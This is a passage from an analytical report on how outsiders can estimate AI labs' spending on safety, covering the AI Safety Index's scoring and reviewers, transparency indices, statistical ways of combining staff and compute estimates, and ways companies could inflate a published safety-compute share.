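|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Yes | No number | 46 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | Yes | No number | 28 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Yes | No number | 40 |
| Meta | 1.32 | Yes | No number | 9 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | Yes | "10+" | 0 |
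| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | No | – | 4 |
| xAI | 0.65 | No | – | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | No | – | 0 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | No | – | 0 |

### What the index contains on resources

Some of the evidence concerns resources, but none of the 37 indicators measures a company's safety budget, number of safety staff or share of compute used for safety. The institute acknowledges, for example, that it can't assess how much companies invest in protecting their models from theft, because they rarely disclose it.

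In its most direct question, the institute asked for the name, mission and "approximate number of full-time equivalent technical staff" of each team that focuses on technical safety research. Only Z.ai gave a number, for a team that works on immediate product safety. OpenAI named two leaders and listed eight subteams and projects. Anthropic wrote that it had "multiple teams working on AI safety research" and named four. Meta named its teams, and Google DeepMind apparently left the question blank. The lists without staff numbers are little better than general assurances.

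Even complete answers would have been hard to compare. The institute asked for full-time equivalents but told companies to count each person once, by primary team, which produces a headcount. It also gave reinforcement learning from human feedback, a typical case of mixed work, as an example of product safety. It didn't ask for total technical staff, which is needed to convert Z.ai's "10+" into a safety share.

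The institute planned to publish every answer, so it told companies not to share confidential information. A company that considered its staff numbers commercially sensitive had to leave them out. It might have shared them if the institute had offered to publish only an industry total.

To measure research output, the institute counted publications that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misuse or misaligned AI. It started from a list by Zach Stein-Perlman, creator of AI Lab Watch, a website that assesses developers' safety practices. It then added work released up to the end of May 2026.

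Paper counts are a poor guide to staffing. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published nine papers on this list in 2025, although the Effective Altruism Forum estimate for that year is 30 technical safety researchers at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. The 2026 counts are also easy to misread. Anthropic's eight papers for 2026 cover only five months, a rate of about 19 a year, which is close to its 20 papers in 2025.

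The annual counts also allow a rough test of Kokotajlo's claim that a "chilling effect" discouraged OpenAI's staff from publishing research on risks. If he was right, the number of papers should have fallen by 2024, when he made the claim, but it rose from two in 2023 to 12 in 2024, then fell to nine in 2025. However, papers can appear long after the work behind them, and the counts don't show which topics researchers avoided.

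The grading sheet on support for outside researchers lists some funding amounts. In February 2026 OpenAI committed $7.5m to the Alignment Project, a research fund created by the UK AI Security Institute. Google DeepMind has a fund that distributes $5m–15m a year, according to an outside website that the sheet cites. Anthropic funds fellows to do four months of safety research, but the sheet gives no total for the program. OpenAI's $7.5m is about 0.02% of its $34bn of costs in 2025. That percentage excludes OpenAI's spending on its own safety staff and compute, so it isn't an estimate of the share of costs that goes to safety.

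When the institute asked OpenAI how it would keep highly capable AI under control, the company cited $25bn committed by the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls it. The money is for curing diseases and for technical work on "AI resilience". OpenAI didn't say how much would go to each, and the foundation's grants are separate from the company's own safety budget.

In their safety frameworks, which explain how they will manage severe risks, developers sometimes promise resources without stating an amount. Meta, for example, promises its director of alignment and risk sufficient "human, financial, and computational resources". It could claim to have kept that promise at almost any level of spending.

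### How much these items can change a grade

The institute set no weights within a domain, so each reviewer decided how much an indicator mattered. If reviewers had weighted all the indicators in a domain equally, the effect of one indicator would be:

**change in overall score = change in the indicator's grade ÷ number of indicators in its domain ÷ 6**

The table applies this to a company whose grade on one item rises from an F (0) to an A (4.0).

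| Item | Weight in the overall score | Gain from F to A |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research output | 1/24 (4.2%) | 0.17 |
| Support for outside researchers | 1/24 (4.2%) | 0.17 |
| Answering the questionnaire | 1/60 (1.7%) | 0.07 |
| Safety culture, including safety teams | 1/144 (0.7%) | 0.03 |

Information about safety teams has little weight because it is part of the evidence on safety culture, which is one of six elements of a single indicator in the safety frameworks domain. On these assumptions, a company would gain more than twice as much by answering the questionnaire as by raising its safety culture grade from F to A.

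Reviewers could choose very different weights. If all of them had based their existential safety grades entirely on research output, raising that grade from F to A would add 0.67 to the overall score. The institute reports that reviewers gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud slightly higher grades for safety frameworks because they have dedicated safety teams, although Alibaba Cloud hadn't answered the question about team sizes.

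A small gain in score can change a company's letter grade when the company is close to a boundary. OpenAI's 2.28 is 0.02 below the 2.3 needed for a C+, and the index's scorecard gives the company a C while the accompanying text gives it a C+. A large increase in safety spending, such as doubling the safety teams' compute, might not raise a lab's grade at all, because reviewers would have no new evidence if the lab published nothing more.

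### The cost of not answering

A company that doesn't answer the questionnaire loses credit on one information-sharing indicator and gives reviewers less evidence of good practice in other domains. The five companies that answered have the highest overall scores, averaging 1.83, while the other four average 0.58. This gap overstates the penalty for not answering, because companies with more to report have more reason to answer. Z.ai answered and Alibaba Cloud did not, yet their scores differ by only 0.01.

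xAI had answered for previous editions but not for this one, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. With equal weights, an A for answering would have added about 0.07 to its score of 0.65. That would have changed its F to a D-, but it would still have been seventh. The missing questionnaire therefore explains little of the fall, unless xAI's answers would have revealed good practices that reviewers couldn't otherwise see. Reviewers also criticised gaps in its testing and harmful uses of its Grok models.

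The institute advised xAI to build a substantial safety team, writing that there was "no evidence of a meaningful safety team". But a company that kept its safety team private might also leave no evidence of one, and the institute accepts that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. Reviewers disagreed about how to treat missing evidence. In the governance domain, some found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted the absence of reports of retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies.

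Companies could skip individual questions and still get credit for answering the questionnaire. Five of the nine companies (56%) replied, but only one of the nine (11%) gave a number for its safety staff. The lower rate is the relevant one for an analyst who wants to measure resources.

### Unverified answers and unfunded policies

The institute states that it can't independently verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. Readers can catch some errors because the institute publishes the companies' answers. For example, a reply about Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro appears under OpenAI's name as well as Google DeepMind's, apparently by mistake. Google DeepMind also answered that it had fully implemented its safety framework, but the grading sheet lists the work as still in progress. A false staff number would be harder to notice because readers would have nothing to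 compare it with.

Reviewers can read a company's safety policy but usually can't see its budget. Under the grading scale, a framework deserves an A if it clearly covers risks, thresholds, safeguards and governance; funding isn't mentioned. If two labs published identical frameworks, but one employed 200 people to carry its framework out and the other employed five, reviewers would have no reason to grade the documents differently. Companies without a framework of their own also received some credit for signing joint safety commitments, which one reviewer dismissed as "generic".

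A grade can also fall when a company weakens a promise, even if its spending stays the same. Reviewers criticised Anthropic for replacing its commitment to pause development with a weaker one that depends on what competitors do. That may be a good reason to trust the company less, but it doesn't show how much Anthropic spends on safety.

Other parts of the index depend less on promises. For risk assessment, the institute collects evidence of tests that companies have already carried out. For current harms, it uses benchmark results and reported incidents.

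### Who chooses the reviewers

The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy organisation, chose the indicators, the evidence and the reviewers. It says in its summary that it wants to create "reputational pressure" on companies to meet higher standards. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The institute organised that statement, so companies get credit for agreeing with the institute. With equal weights, endorsing the statement can count as much as answering the questionnaire.

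The reviewers have strong views. Six are academics, and the seventh, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. The reviewer David Krueger called companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous" in a comment that the Future of Life Institute published with the results.

The institute defends its method on several grounds. It chose volunteer reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. They graded companies against fixed standards and could choose how to weight the evidence. The institute also publishes the grading sheets and invites corrections. But it concedes that reviewers' backgrounds "inevitably shape their judgments".

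Publishing the evidence is the best of these safeguards, because a sceptic can use it to regrade the companies. However, the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether reviewers broadly agreed or one harsh reviewer pulled down an average. If it published the grades without names, readers could check whether leaving out any one reviewer changed the ranking. A severe panel would lower every company's grade without necessarily changing the order. The institute's influence is therefore more reason to doubt the Fs than to doubt that Anthropic did better than Mistral, unless the reviewers favor the kinds of safety work that some companies do.

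### Scoring disclosure instead

Researchers at Stanford and other universities avoid some of these judgments by scoring only what companies disclose. The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), presented the index as a way to encourage developers to share more information. The latest, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on a 100-point scale.

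Nine of their indicators concern compute, including how much a company used to build its main model and how it allocates compute. Companies earn credit for disclosing this information, whatever the amounts. A lab that disclosed giving 1% of its compute to safety would score as well on the allocation indicator as one that disclosed giving 20%, and both would score higher than a lab that gave 30% but kept it secret.

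The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. The researchers changed many of the indicators and the set of companies between 2024 and 2025, so the 18-point fall doesn't measure how much less open the industry became. Without xAI and Midjourney, which scored 14 each, the 2025 average would have been about 46.

The researchers also changed how they collected the information. In 2024 they scored companies that submitted their own transparency reports. In 2025 six companies, including Anthropic and xAI, didn't submit one, so the researchers searched for the information themselves. Wan and colleagues found that companies preparing their own reports score considerably higher, so part of the fall may reflect less cooperation with the researchers. But some of the decline was real. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions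 in 2024 but not in 2025.

Requests for information can also produce new evidence. In 2024 companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, and several disclosed their training compute for the first time, which earned them points. The Future of Life Institute had no indicator that specifically rewarded companies for giving a staff number, which may be one reason only Z.ai gave one.

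### Scoring policy or practice

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, rates the safety frameworks that companies publish. It considers how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks and assign responsibility for them. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence for the safety frameworks domain, but its own reviewers assign the grades. AI Lab Watch has a broader scope, covering what companies do to prevent catastrophic harm. As of July 2026, it had not been updated for ten months.

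| Index | What it mainly measures | Evidence on safety resources |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | A mixture of practice, policy and disclosure | Paper counts, some grants, one question about staff |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Disclosure | Credit for disclosing compute, whatever the amount |
| SaferAI's ratings | Published policy | Little beyond what frameworks promise |
| AI Lab Watch | Practice | A list of safety papers |

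The Future of Life Institute drew on SaferAI's ratings and AI Lab Watch for its AI Safety Index, so the three are not independent opinions. An error in Stein-Perlman's list of papers, for example, could affect two indices at once.

### How two indices can rank a company differently

Suppose two indices use the same ten yes-or-no questions, but the first counts blanks as failures and the second ignores them. Lab A answers six questions and earns credit for five, while Lab B answers all ten and earns credit for six. Lab B scores higher on the first index (60% to 50%), and Lab A scores higher on the second (83% to 60%).

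| | Blanks count as failures | Blanks ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 5 ÷ 10 = 50% | 5 ÷ 6 = 83% |
| Lab B | 6 ÷ 10 = 60% | 6 ÷ 10 = 60% |

The two indices use the same answers, but Lab B scores higher on the first and Lab A scores higher on the second. If Lab A had answered every question, it would have got between five and nine right, so the available evidence doesn't show which lab is better.

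Like corporate sustainability ratings, indices also disagree because they measure different things. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers placed OpenAI above Google DeepMind, while Wan and colleagues scored Google higher. The institute credits OpenAI with a broader set of tests and varied work with outside testers, while Google disclosed more of the information that Wan and colleagues look for. Neither ranking is evidence that one company spends more on safety than the other. The paper counts and grants in the grading sheets are more useful than the scores for comparing spending, because they don't depend on reviewers' weightings.

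## Combining estimates that disagree

Anthropic says that 6% of its R&D compute went to safety in one week of July 2026. Glass.ai's count of 119 safety staff at Anthropic is about 2% of the 5,300 people the company employed in September. Both numbers could be right, because one measures compute and the other measures staff. An analyst who wants a single estimate should first convert the numbers to the same unit, denominator, date and definition. The analyst should then remove any number that rests on the same source as another, and give each remaining number a range and a likely direction of error before combining them.

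### Correcting the date and the denominator

Glass.ai's count dates from March 2026, so it should be compared with a March headcount. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026), the S-1 also gives a headcount of about 940 for the end of 2024. *How many employees does Anthropic have?* (2026), by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, gives 4,000 for the first quarter of 2026. The Information gave around 3,000 on a page last updated in May.

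| Basis for the March 2026 headcount | Employees | 119 as a share |
|---|---|---|
| The Information | 3,000 | 4.0% |
| Filings, constant percentage growth from September 2025 | 3,200 | 3.7% |
| Revelio Labs | 4,000 | 3.0% |
| Filings, equal monthly increases from the end of 2024 | 4,050 | 2.9% |

The last row is the easiest to reject, because equal monthly increases would put the workforce at 2,800 in September 2025, when the company had only about 2,000 employees. Revelio Labs' figures also look too high. They exceed those in the filings by 43% for the end of 2024 and by about 26% for September 2025. If the excess was still 26% in March, the real headcount was about 3,200, the same as in the second row. That makes 3.7% the best estimate of safety's share of all staff.

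The denominators still don't match, because Anthropic's 6% leaves out the compute that serves customers, while the 3.7% includes salespeople and lawyers. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* (2026) summarises a company report, based on internal employment records, that found technical employees had fallen from 61% to 56% of staff over a year. At 56%, Anthropic had about 1,800 technical employees in March, and 119 is 6.6% of them.

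Correcting the date and the denominator raises the staff share from 2.2% to 6.6%, slightly above the compute share. The close match is partly luck, because some technical employees build products rather than do research, and some of the people Glass.ai counted may not be technical. Using Revelio Labs' data for the denominator would raise the staff share to about 10%. Its headcount for Anthropic is higher, but it classes only 29% of employees as engineers. Anthropic's own records are probably a better guide to how many employees are technical.

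Definitions are harder to align, because Glass.ai's list of safety work was broader than the one behind Anthropic's compute figure. The narrower count of technical safety researchers, scaled up for Anthropic's growth, came to about 65 people in March, or 3.6% of technical staff. An analyst who can't tell which definition better fits the compute figure should keep both staff shares and give a range that reflects the difference.

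### Converting to money

The weighted average used for the invented lab also works here, assuming again that compute is 80% of research cost and that safety researchers cost as much as their colleagues:

**safety's share of money = 0.8 × compute share + 0.2 × staff share**

With the compute share at 6%, a staff share of 2% gives 0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 2% = 5.2%, and a staff share of 15% gives 7.8%. A difference of 13 percentage points in the staff share therefore changes the estimated share of spending by 2.6 points. These staff shares are deliberately far apart. Among 1,800 technical employees, 2% is 36 people, fewer than the narrow count, and 15% is 270, which would mean that Glass.ai found less than half of the safety staff.

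The 80% and 20% are assumptions, but the S-1 allows a rough check. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (2026), Anthropic spent $1.711bn on personnel in the third quarter of 2026 and $4.8bn in the first nine months. Epoch AI (2026) puts compute and infrastructure spending at nearly $10bn for the third quarter.

Compute was therefore about 85% of compute and personnel costs combined, but these costs include compute for serving customers and pay for sales staff. If two thirds of the compute was for R&D, as in the first half of the year, and technical staff made up 56–100% of the personnel cost, R&D compute would be 79–87% of research cost in the third quarter. The same calculation gives 66–77% for the first half, before the jump in compute spending. An 80% share is reasonable for the July week but too high for earlier in the year.

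| Compute's share of research cost | Staff share 2% | Staff share 6% | Staff share 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4.8% | 6.0% | 8.7% |
| 80% | 5.2% | 6.0% | 7.8% |
| 90% | 5.6% | 6.0% | 6.9% |

If the compute and staff shares are equal, the split between them makes no difference. The further apart they are, the more it matters.

These weights come from the budget, not from how reliable each source is. An analyst who distrusts the staff count should widen its range rather than cut its weight to 10%, because staff would still account for 20% of the cost.

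AI agents don't need a separate term, because Anthropic's R&D compute costs already include its own use of Claude. The Financial Express article reports that agents in Anthropic's research teams worked 19 times as many hours as people did in August, but counting agents as staff would count them twice.

### Removing repeats

Soni, Business Today, Ghaffary, EconoTimes and Infobae all took the 6% figure from one Anthropic post, so their articles count as a single estimate. Similarly, Mint reprinted Olson's column with the Glass.ai count, and thezvi and IBTimes UK both took the figure of 5,300 employees from the S-1.

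A repeated figure is harder to recognise when someone has used it to calculate another. The budget reconstruction that put safety at 4.3–4.9% of Anthropic's R&D expenses uses both the 6% and the 119 as inputs, so averaging it with them as a third estimate would count each source twice.

Listing the original observations behind every estimate is a useful check. Estimates of Anthropic's safety share rest on only three: the company's own measurement, Glass.ai's search, and the narrower count of safety researchers. The last two, both staff counts, overlap because both drew on company websites.

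### Giving each estimate a range

The compute figure could be too high or too low, so the 3–10% range from the budget reconstruction is suitable here too, though that range rests on judgement.

The staff share is more likely to be too low than too high, as counts from public profiles usually are. A range of 2–15% covers the narrow definition at the low end and a search that missed half the staff at the high end. The staff count is from March and the compute figure from July, so combining them also assumes the staff share didn't change much in between.

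### Bounds

The most cautious way to combine the estimates is to calculate the lowest and highest results that the ranges allow. With the weights at 80% and 20%, the lowest is 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 2% = 2.8% and the highest is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 15% = 11%. This doesn't show which values in between are more likely, but the analyst can do it without knowing how the errors are distributed or whether they are related.

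Bounds can be informative even when one input is missing. Suppose an analyst accepts the 6% and the 80% but doesn't know the staff share, which could be anything from 0 to 100%. Safety's share of money is then between 4.8% and 24.8%. The upper limit is useless, but a critic who accepts those two inputs can't argue for a share below 4.8%.

The economist Charles Manski, who developed much of the theory of such bounds, argued in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (2003) that a conclusion becomes less credible as its assumptions get stronger. An analyst can therefore publish the widest bounds first and then narrow them one assumption at a time, so that readers can stop before the first assumption they reject.

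If two sources give bounds for the same quantity, the true value must lie where the bounds overlap. Bounds of 3–7% and 5–12% together give 5–7%. If they don't overlap, at least one of them is wrong, and averaging their midpoints would hide that.

### Weighted averages

Averaging is appropriate for estimates of the same quantity. The usual method weights each estimate by 1 ÷ (standard error)², so one with half the standard error of another gets four times the weight.

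Suppose an analyst estimating Anthropic's March headcount assigns a standard error of 200 to the 3,200 from the filings and 400 to Revelio Labs' 4,000. Inverse-variance weighting gives them weights of 80% and 20%, and the average is 3,360, with a standard error of about 180.

The result is probably too high, even though it looks more precise than either input. Revelio Labs' figures were above the company's own on both dates when an outsider could compare them, and averaging doesn't remove an error that always goes in the same direction. The analyst should first correct the 4,000 estimate, which brings it to about 3,200. But the correction uses the filings, so agreement between the two numbers is no longer independent confirmation.

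### Why dependent estimates give false precision

The usual formula for the error of an average assumes that the estimates' errors are independent. The errors of two searches of public profiles are not independent, because both searches miss people who have no profile.

Suppose several analysts search public profiles for the invented lab's safety researchers, who are 8% of its research staff. Each gets 6%, with a standard error of 2 percentage points. If *n* estimates have the same standard error *σ*, and the correlation between the errors of any two is *ρ*, then:

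**standard error of the average = σ × √((1 + (n − 1) × ρ) ÷ n)**

The table shows the 95% range around 6% in two cases, one where the errors are independent (*ρ* = 0) and one where four fifths of their variance comes from a shared cause, such as missing profiles (*ρ* = 0.8).

| Number of searches | Range if independent | Range if the correlation is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1–9.9% | 2.1–9.9% |
| 2 | 3.2–8.8% | 2.3–9.7% |
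| 10 | 4.8–7.2% | 2.5–9.5% |

An analyst who treated two searches as independent would report a range 5.6 points wide, when it should be 7.4. If the analyst treated ten searches as independent, the range would be 2.4 points wide and would exclude the true 8%. At a correlation of 0.8, even a thousand searches would leave a margin of about ±3.5 points. One estimate from a different kind of source, such as a staff survey, would help more than another eight searches.

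Outsiders rarely have enough data to calculate the correlation. They can work out the result for correlations of 0, 0.5 and 0.8, and report the widest range if they can't rule out a high correlation.

### Bayesian updating

An analyst can use Bayesian updating to include evidence that can't be averaged because it isn't a number, such as Anthropic's complaint that Glass.ai's count "materially understates" its safety staff. The analyst assigns a probability to each possible value, judges how likely the evidence would be if that value were true, multiplies the two, and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%.

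Suppose an analyst who has seen Glass.ai's count of 119 considers whether Anthropic had 120, 240 or 360 safety staff in March. Anthropic might have complained even if the count was right, because 119 looked bad for the company. So the analyst puts the chance of a complaint at 50% if the true number was 120, and higher if it was 240 or 360.

| True number | Probability before | Chance of the complaint | Probability after | Safety's share of money |
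|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 40% | 50% | 27% | 6.1% |
| 240 | 40% | 90% | 48% | 7.5% |
| 360 | 20% | 95% | 25% | 8.8% |

The last column divides each number by 1,800 technical employees and applies the formula for money, with the compute share at 6%. The complaint raises the average estimate only from 7.2% to about 7.4%, partly because a company might also have complained about accurate numbers, and partly because staff are a small part of the budget.

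Counting the complaint twice, once from Bloomberg's column and once from Mint's copy, would wrongly lower the probability of 120 to 17%.

The method's main weakness is that the starting probabilities are opinions. Someone who initially gave 120 people a probability of 80%, and the other two 10% each, would still give 120 people a probability of 68% after the complaint. An analyst should publish the starting values so that readers can substitute their own. If reasonable starting values lead to very different answers, the evidence is too weak to settle the matter, and reporting bounds is more honest.

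### When not to combine

Before averaging two figures, an analyst can check whether both could be exactly right because they measure different things. If so, the average measures neither. For example, safety and alignment roles were about 4% of Anthropic's job openings in May 2026, and adding trust and safety and legal roles raised the share to 21%. Averaging the two gives 12.5%, which doesn't correspond to either definition of safety work.

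Anthropic's 6% and 12% also fail this test because they have different denominators. An average that included OpenAI's 20% pledge would be just as meaningless. It is better to report such figures side by side, each with its denominator.

Sometimes an analyst can convert an estimate from one definition to another. If a source lists security staff separately, subtracting them may make its count comparable with one that excludes them. If the source gives only a total, the analyst has to guess how many to subtract, and that guess may add more uncertainty than the extra estimate removes.

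### One method used repeatedly

Estimating the level of safety investment may require several methods, but a single flawed method can be better for showing whether it is rising or falling. Suppose the safety share of the invented lab's staff falls from 8% to 6%, and a search always finds half of the safety staff. The measured share will fall from 4% to 3%, which is also a drop of a quarter. If the analyst switches in the second year to a better search that finds nine tenths, the measured share will rise from 4% to 5.4% even though the true share fell.

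Revelio Labs' series for Anthropic's headcount, for example, is too high throughout, but it gets the direction of change right and the rate roughly right. It shows growth of 84% between the end of 2024 and September 2025, while the filings imply about 109%. Comparing Revelio Labs' figure of 4,000 for March with the 3,000 on The Information's May page would wrongly suggest that the company had lost a quarter of its staff in a period of rapid hiring.

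*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety? (2026)*, a post on fi-le.net, uses one method to estimate how safety's share of three companies' publications changed over several years. Its author collected 86 blog posts from Anthropic, 59 from OpenAI and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, had a language model judge from each title whether the work was about safety, and used a statistical model to estimate the trends. The estimated share fell clearly at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at Google DeepMind.

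The levels aren't comparable between companies, because a paper in an index is much less significant than a post on a company's front page. The author also thinks OpenAI sets a higher bar for posts than Anthropic does. These differences matter less for the trend within one company, as long as its publishing habits stay the same. Anthropic's habits may have changed, however. The author notes that its product teams may simply have started posting more.

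The AI Safety Index counts 18 Anthropic safety papers in 2023 and 2024 combined and 20 in 2025 alone, which fits that explanation. Safety's share of posts could therefore have fallen while safety research grew, if everything else the company published grew faster. Publications are only a partial indicator, and neither series shows how safety's share of spending changed.

A consistent series also needs a stable denominator. If safety staff had stayed at 6.6% of Anthropic's technical employees while technical employees shrank from 61% to 56% of the workforce, safety's share of all staff would have fallen from 4.0% to 3.7% because the company hired more salespeople.

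### How to report an estimate

Epoch AI's estimates of developers' computing capacity are a good model for the format. Epoch AI first defines the quantity as the compute a developer uses, whether or not the developer owns it, and then gives a median and a 90% range for each company. For Anthropic in December 2025, the median was the equivalent of 1.19 million H100 chips, and the range was 842,000 to 1.72 million. OpenAI's median was higher than Google DeepMind's, but the ranges overlapped, so Epoch AI wrote only that OpenAI "may have had" a narrow lead.

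An estimate of safety investment needs a few more entries, above all the assumption that would change it most. For Anthropic this is the 6%. Replacing it with 3% or 10% moves the estimate to 3.7% or 9.3%, while replacing the staff share with 2% or 15% moves it only to 5.2% or 7.8%. A second published week of compute data would therefore be worth more than a better headcount. A completed form might look like this:

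| Entry | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Quantity and unit | Safety's share of spending on R&D compute and technical staff, in money |
| Period | One week in July for compute; March for staff |
| Definition of safety | Alignment, interpretability and evaluations for compute; Glass.ai's broader list for staff |
| Estimate | About 6% |
| Range | 3–11%, from bounds on the compute and staff shares; not a confidence interval |
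| Original sources | Anthropic's compute measurement, Glass.ai's staff count, the S-1 for costs and headcount |
| Shared sources | The compute and staff figures are independent; press reports of each are repeats |
| Likely direction of error | Too low for staff; unclear for compute |
| Assumption that would change it most | That 6% was typical of other weeks and that Anthropic sorted its projects correctly |

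## How a published safety figure can be inflated

The estimate of Anthropic's safety share depends mainly on the 6% figure that the company measured itself. Anthropic published that figure voluntarily, and no law or contract depended on it. If regulators or investors rewarded a high safety share, companies would have more reason to raise theirs, and they could do so without making anything safer.

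This problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when policymakers use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its popular form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

The invented lab spends $120m of its $4bn of R&D compute on safety, which is 3%. To reach 5%, it could move $80m of compute from capabilities work to safety work and accept slower progress on its models. It could instead relabel $80m of existing projects as safety, which would cost almost nothing.

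### Why the pressure may grow

Several proposals from 2026 would set legal requirements for how developers divide their compute. The AI Futures Project suggests that the US government require developers to use a minimum share of their compute for safety research, starting at about 5% and perhaps rising to 25%. Dean and Larsen propose limiting capabilities work instead, and estimate the effect of a 15% cap. The company in their example uses 66% of its compute for capabilities, so it would have a strong reason to relabel that work. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, prefer incentives for companies to move resources out of the riskiest research if automated AI research passes a danger threshold.

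A minimum for safety compute helps only if it changes what companies do. In one scenario in Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe starts at 75% and falls to 51% if a company moves compute from serving customers to safety work at the right time. If the company only relabelled its existing work as safety, the chance would stay at 75%.

The AI Futures Project expects some companies to cheat. It chose 5% of compute as a starting point because the policy would still be acceptable if companies effectively spent all of that compute on capabilities. The policy would also require companies to publish their results and most of their code, so a company that did capabilities research under the safety label would pay for all the compute and share the benefits with its competitors.

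Publication gives companies less reason to disguise capabilities work, but they could still pad their safety work. A company that had to reach 25% could run enormous experiments of little value and publish every result.

### Six ways to raise the share

The table shows how the invented lab could publish a safety share above 3% without doing any more safety work.

| Method | What the lab does | Published share |
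|---|---|---|
| Relabelling mixed work | Counts $80m of mixed projects as safety | 5% |
| Choosing a favourable week | Reports the best of 13 weeks, if weekly shares have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point | About 4.7% |
| Shrinking the denominator | Leaves out $1bn of large training runs | 4% |
| Using outside compute | Pays a contractor to do $1.5bn of its capabilities work | 4.8% |
| Counting idle chips | Reserves $200m of unused capacity for safety | 8% |
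| Announcing a multi-year total | Compares five years of safety compute, $600m, with one year's R&D compute | 15% |

Relabelling can greatly inflate a safety figure because safety is such a small category. In Dean and Larsen's example, capabilities R&D takes 64% of compute and other R&D takes 4%. If the company relabelled one sixteenth of its capabilities R&D as other R&D, the share for other R&D would double to 8%, while the capabilities share would fall only to 60%. An outsider tracking the capabilities share might not notice the change.

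Anthropic published its July figure in September, so it could have compared several weeks before choosing one to report, though there is no evidence that it did. A company that knows in advance which week will count could also delay safety jobs until that week. If the invented lab did two weeks' worth of safety work in one week and put off capabilities work to make room, its safety share for that week would be 6%. Reports that cover every week, like the fortnightly ones Dean and Larsen suggest, would prevent both.

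Companies can also shrink the denominator through reasonable-looking choices about what counts as R&D. Gan counts all compute spending except what serves paying customers, which is at least 73% of the total in one frontier lab's accounts. That share matches Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware also subtracts free access to Claude, which lowers Anthropic's share to at least 66%. If Anthropic spent $356m on safety compute in that period, that would be 5.4% of the larger R&D figure, 6% of the smaller one and 4% of all compute spending.

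A developer could outsource capabilities work by paying another company to generate training data with AI. The compute would belong to the supplier, and the developer's accounts would show a data purchase. The AI Futures Project proposes that developers agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on customers' data. Without the second commitment, a company could do capabilities work and label it customer service. Dean and Larsen's example company trains on the output of about 2% of its compute under that label, and they count that 2% as capabilities.

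A company can inflate its safety figure with idle chips if it reports the compute it has assigned rather than the compute it has used. Dean and Larsen's example company has 7% of its compute idle, including spare machines, chips down for repairs and new racks not yet in use. If it described this compute as reserved for safety research, its reported safety share would rise from 4% to 11%. The same company reaches 11% in their second example by actually moving compute out of capabilities.

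Using old chips for safety work can similarly inflate the safety share if a company counts chip-hours without adjusting for power. Suppose a lab uses 9,700 new chips for capabilities and 300 for safety, a safety share of 3%. If it replaces the 300 with 1,200 old chips that are each a quarter as powerful, safety has the same computing power as before but 11% of the chips.

Multi-year totals sound large because they add up spending that would have happened anyway. The invented lab spends $200m a year on safety staff and compute, so it could announce "$1bn for safety over five years" without increasing that spending. If its $5bn R&D budget doubled every year, $1bn would be 0.6% of its R&D spending over the five years, compared with 4% now.

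Such a total is even harder to interpret if the company contributes in kind. In October 2026 the White House announced that 11 companies had pledged $2.4bn in compute credits and software for the Genesis Mission, a federal program that applies AI to science. According to The Vanguard USA's *Genesis Mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms*, the announcement did not give the delivery period for the credits or the method used to value them. If a company values credits at list price and providing them costs half that, a $150m pledge costs it $75m. A developer could also value free compute for outside safety researchers at list price.

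### Deception and drift

Dean and Larsen list seven attacks on a published breakdown of compute. In their diagram, five occur when a company logs its computing jobs and two when it weights and classifies those jobs. Lifland groups attacks by whether the company convinces an auditor of a false breakdown of the compute the auditor sees, or does the forbidden work on compute the auditor doesn't see.

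Some ways of inflating the figure require lying. An executive who orders staff to log a training run as a safety experiment is deceiving the public, and so are employees who do it without telling their managers. But Dean and Larsen warn that some of the attacks that worry them most can happen without explicit deception, especially using external compute and misclassifying capabilities work. For example, a manager may hire a data supplier because it is cheaper, without ever thinking about the safety share.

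Classification can drift in the same way. Suppose $400m of the invented lab's R&D compute goes to projects that could reasonably go in either category. Before the lab has a target, its managers class a quarter of this compute as safety. After the lab adopts one, they count more of the doubtful projects as safety, which raises the proportion to half. The lab's safety share rises by 2.5 percentage points, although the research is the same and each classification is defensible.

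Even unbiased mistakes inflate a small category. Suppose reviewers at the lab wrongly class 2% of capabilities compute as safety and 2% of safety compute as capabilities. The first mistake adds about $78m to safety and the second removes about $2m, so the lab would report that 4.9% of its compute went to safety when the true share was 3%. A company could therefore publish a figure more than 60% too high while trying to be accurate.

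Dean and Larsen recommend that companies state in their reports that they are not using external compute or misclassifying work to get around the rules. Executives who sign such a statement have a reason to check whether the company is drifting from the rules, and would find it harder to claim later that nobody had asked.

### What companies do when a number pays

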